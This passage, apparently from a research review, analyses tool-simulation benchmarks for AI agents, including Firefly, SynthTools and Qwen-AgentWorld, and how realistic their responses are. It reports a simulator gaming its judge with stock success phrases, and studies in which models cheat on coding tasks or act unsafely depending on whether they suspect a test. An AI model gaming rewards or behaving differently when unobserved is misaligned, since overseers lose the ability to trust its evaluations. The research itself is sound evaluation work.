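The team's structure may explain the small gain. A separate agent writes the final program and can't run the hidden tests, so it might alter a program that had passed or prefer one from an agent without the tool. The model, with 7 billion parameters, may also have been too small to fix its errors in three retries. Recording how often a passing program reached the final answer unchanged would distinguish between these explanations.

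In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of cheaper teams, losing access to the hidden tests accounts for at most about 1.7 points of lost accuracy. On the same two coding benchmarks and with the same team layout, one method for removing agents lowered accuracy by 5.75 points in teams with the hidden tests and by 4.0 points in teams without tools. Another figure for teams without tools, a drop of 1.67 points, also includes mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, so comparing it with the 5.75-point drop would overstate the effect.

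## Firefly: replaying recorded API calls and judging realism

SLATE's stored outputs came from a language model, so there are no real responses to compare them with. *Firefly*, from May 2026, calls real online services, saves every request and response, and only then creates tasks whose answers are in the recordings. When an agent later attempts a task, a simulator answers its calls from the recordings instead of contacting the services. The recorded outputs act as ground-truth labels because they supply both the tool's responses and the answers used for scoring.

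### From recordings to tasks

The tools come from public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol. The researchers kept 240 of roughly 3,000 servers, with 993 tools in total. They dropped servers that needed a login or stored state between calls. This makes replay much easier, because a response never depends on the agent's earlier calls. But the filter excludes much of what agents do in a shop or an office, where one call changes what the next one returns.

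A language model then explored the tools by making chains of calls. When it picked tools at random in an early trial, nearly all the resulting tasks were single lookups. So the researchers had a model judge which tools' outputs could be used as inputs to which others, and limited each step to tools that could follow from earlier ones. This produced 9,749 explorations. A model chose some of the recorded calls from an exploration, wrote a question based on them and took the answer from their outputs. After a second model screened the questions, 5,144 tasks remained, 200 of them for testing.

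One task is to find which domain is older, amazon.com or netflix.com, and by how many years. The reference trajectory has two calls to a domain lookup tool. The recorded outputs give 1994 and 1997, so the answer is amazon.com, by three years.

The researchers' own audit doesn't support their description of labels made this way as correct by construction. When human annotators checked 50 of the accepted tasks, the tool outputs fully supported the recorded answer in only 80%. The outputs are real, but a model fills in the answer from them and can make mistakes. In total, 22% of the tasks had at least one fault, counting also unclear instructions and questions with several defensible answers.

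### How the simulator answers a call

The simulator first looks for a recorded call with exactly the same input. If it finds one, it returns the recorded output unchanged. Otherwise, it passes the most similar recorded calls to a language model. If the agent's request means the same as a recorded one, for example when a search term is plural instead of singular, the model also returns the recorded output. If the request differs in a minor way, such as asking for CSV instead of JSON, the model writes a new response based on the recorded outputs. If the request means something else, the agent gets an error.

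| Outcome | Share of all calls | Share of delivered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, recorded output | 33.1% | 50.7% |
| Same meaning, recorded output | 18.4% | 28.2% |
| Minor difference, newly written response | 13.8% | 21.1% |
| Error | 34.7% | – |

The first two rows add up to the 78.9% of delivered responses that *Firefly* reports as byte-identical to real API outputs. That figure excludes errors, and only 51.5% of all calls received a real output. In the second row, the output is real but belongs to a slightly different request. A search engine may return different pages for "laptop" and "laptops", but a byte comparison can't detect the mismatch because it checks only whether the output is in the store.

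The percentages also depend on the agent. They come from 124,765 calls made by one small model, Qwen3-4B, before training and at 15 points during its training in this simulator. Other agents might word their calls differently and get fewer exact matches.

Firefly's errors are its least realistic part. A real service rejects malformed requests, but this simulator also rejects valid ones that nobody recorded. An agent that searched the web for amazon.com's registration date could get an error just because no exploration included a similar search. The researchers argue that calls far from every recording are unlikely to be necessary and that the agent can try again. An error does reveal less about the reference trajectory than SLATE's default reply, because the store combines calls from all the explorations and a call that is wrong for the current task can still succeed.

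The test results suggest that faulty tasks and unjustified errors lowered the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and the trained Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, each solved 57.0% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers attribute the small model's limit to its size, but that doesn't explain why a much stronger model got the same score. Wrong labels and rejected valid calls probably account for part of the remaining 43%.

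### Why the task's own recordings come first

When the simulator searches the store, it ranks calls from the current task's reference trajectory ahead of all others, because many services return different values over time. Suppose a task asks what 50 shares of a company are worth. The exploration behind the task recorded a price of $182.40, so the stored answer is $9,120. Another exploration made the same call three days later and recorded $175.10. If the simulator returned the later price, an agent that did everything right would answer $8,755 and fail.

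When the agent's request exactly matches a recorded call, this ranking leaks nothing, because the agent gets what the real service returned for that request at the time. Near matches can cause answer leakage, as defined for label-based tools. For example, if the task concerns the weather in Portland, Maine, and the agent asks only for "Portland", a real service might return the weather for Portland, Oregon, the larger city. The simulator's language model is given the reference call for Maine first and may treat the two requests as equivalent. The agent then gets the right temperature from an ambiguous request.

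The researchers test for leakage only indirectly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify how far each call deviated from the recorded ones. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the reference calls, while in failed runs 66.8% deviated strongly. They reason that if the ranking leaked answers, agents would succeed even when their calls deviated strongly, which is the opposite of what they found.

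This pattern would appear with or without a leak, because the answer comes from the reference calls and successful runs will usually contain more of them. A leak like the one in the Portland example would involve calls that deviate only slightly, which the argument doesn't cover. These make up 10.4% of the calls in successful runs, and another 13.8% deviated strongly. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers cite the 13.8% as evidence that agents can succeed by alternative routes, but by the logic of their leakage check it could equally be a sign of leakage.

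A direct test would compare the same agents with and without the ranking on tasks whose data don't change, such as looking up domain registration dates. The ranking isn't needed to keep those answers valid, so any gain from it would be suspicious. *Firefly* reports no run without the ranking.

After training in the simulator, Qwen3-4B also improved on MCPMark, where the tools actually run. Its success rate rose from 40.0% to 60.0% on file tasks and from 9.5% to 13.3% on the harder database tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that had only learned to exploit the ranking wouldn't have improved there. But it doesn't show whether the ranking inflates scores on Firefly's own test.

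Those scores also depend on the models behind the benchmark. The researchers re-tested all 15 training checkpoints with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the simulator's language model and the judge of final answers. Scores rose by 4.2 percentage points on average, though the checkpoints kept nearly the same order. Because both roles changed at once, the result doesn't show which change caused the rise.

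### Comparing simulated responses with real ones

A fifth of the responses that Firefly's agents received were newly written, and the 78.9% figure doesn't measure the quality of those responses. The researchers report one check on them, which found that 0.65% of those that looked like JSON weren't valid JSON. Valid JSON can still contain the wrong number. A better test is to compare the simulator's response with a working tool's response to the same call.

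SynthTools made such a comparison using 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs, and its simulator matched them in 151 of 161 calls. Castellani and colleagues gave the simulator the same starting data as the programs and made about eight calls per tool. All ten mismatches came from six of the tools, so the simulator got roughly one in five calls to those tools wrong. An agent that relied on one of them would get far more wrong responses than the overall match rate of 94% suggests.

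Two responses agree here if they give the same outcome, even if the text differs. In one published example, the program reports "Cabin change successful" and a payment of 1,800. The simulator's longer reply adds that the new cabin is business class and that the price is in yuan. Castellani and colleagues count this as a precise match. This standard is reasonable for judging whether the simulator follows the tool's logic, but it doesn't show whether an agent could handle the real tool's format.

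*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares simulated responses with real ones in more detail. Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models to predict how seven kinds of environment, including search engines and command-line terminals, respond to an agent. The test set has 2,170 cases from real agent runs. A judge model compares each simulated response with the real one and scores the simulated one from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual correctness, consistency, resemblance to the real environment's behaviour, and completeness. The average is then rescaled to between 0 and 100.

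The best simulator scored 58.71 overall. The highest score was 70.10 for tool calls but only 37.82 for search, because a simulator lacks information about what is on the web at a given moment. Three different judge models all rated the simulated responses highest on format and consistency and lowest on factual correctness.

The rubric is lenient where a simulator lacks the information to give the correct answer. The result of a computation must match exactly, but the version number of software that was already installed only has to be plausible. An agent may choose a repair based on that version number, so a plausible but wrong one could make the agent fail without lowering the simulator's score. The rubric also doesn't show whether errors favour the scored answer, which HindAudit's signal retention helps to detect.

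Judge models can also be fooled. While training against a similar rubric, the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its responses because the judge rewarded them. The team then based part of the reward on automated checks by a program and judged predictable content by exact match.

A simulator can also be less helpful than the real tool. To train search agents, the Qwen team instructed the simulator to keep full answers out of its search summaries. Agents trained this way went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while agents trained with a live search engine dropped to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agents did better on a test with real searches, 50.3% against 45.6%, so the restriction was useful for training. But a benchmark with the same restriction would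 penalise an agent for relying on summaries that are usually sufficient in practice.

### Delays, stale data and memory

All these measures compare text, so they ignore response time. If a real service takes 40 seconds to answer and the simulator answers at once, the two responses can still be identical. An agent that gives up after 10 seconds would do well in the benchmark and fail with the real service.

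Stale data can also pass a byte comparison. Each replayed call returns what the service returned on the day of the recording, and a single run can mix recordings from several days. Suppose an agent converts a share price from dollars to euros, using the price from the task's own recording and the exchange rate from another exploration made two weeks later. Both responses are real, but the result may not match the share's value in euros on either day.

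Plausible errors are hard to catch without the real response, as with SDBench's invented results. Firefly limits these errors by rejecting calls frequently, but it also rejects valid ones. The researchers could measure how many errors remain by hiding recorded outputs from the simulator and comparing its answers with them. The same test would suit SDBench's gatekeeper.

When tools change data, a simulator must also keep its replies consistent across calls. If an agent views a shopping cart, removes an item and views the cart again, a simulator that stores one reply per call will still show the removed item. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving the language model that simulates an application the history of earlier calls to that application. In their example, the simulator invents a cart with five products. After the agent removes two, the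 simulator lists the other three with the correct subtotal, tax and total.

A judge model accepted 96.0% of 26,716 responses from 1,000 of these simulated runs, which leaves about one rejected response per run. For the 469 calls whose correct response depended on an earlier change, the acceptance rate was 88.7%. If a task needed five such calls and errors were independent, all five would be right 0.887^5 ≈ 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues drew the sample from successful runs, so the acceptance rate over all runs may be lower.

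They also trained agents on runs from a simulator without the history. These agents scored lower than agents trained with the full simulator in all 28 comparisons. The largest gap was 26.8 percentage points, on AppWorld, a benchmark with working applications.

### Whether models can tell the difference

Researchers can also measure realism by asking a model which of two runs is real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this with coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They had a newer model continue the sessions while another model simulated the tools, then showed a judge model the real and simulated continuations. At first, the judge took the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the simulator had several aids:

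- the tool calls and responses from the original session
- a searchable collection of calls from other sessions
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- read-only access to network services

The original session also lets the simulator reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. But a simulated response can be wrong even when it looks convincing, as with the invented white cell count.

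None of these studies tests whether agents notice that tool responses are simulated from labels, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes recreations of 50 real coding sessions from their first message, so that an unusual task couldn't give the test away. Even with the best single technique for making the simulation realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked out the real session more than 80% of the time. But an agent that can identify a simulation when asked may not notice one while working, or may not act on its suspicion. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used real instructions, tool definitions and code to raise the share of comparisons in which a judge took the simulated session for real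 from 4.6% to 32.8%. This didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its coding tasks. In *SayDo* (2026), where models control simulated robots, the models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 6% of runs with hazardous tasks, but they rarely remarked that the environment was simulated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though the more obviously dangerous tasks may have aroused more suspicion.
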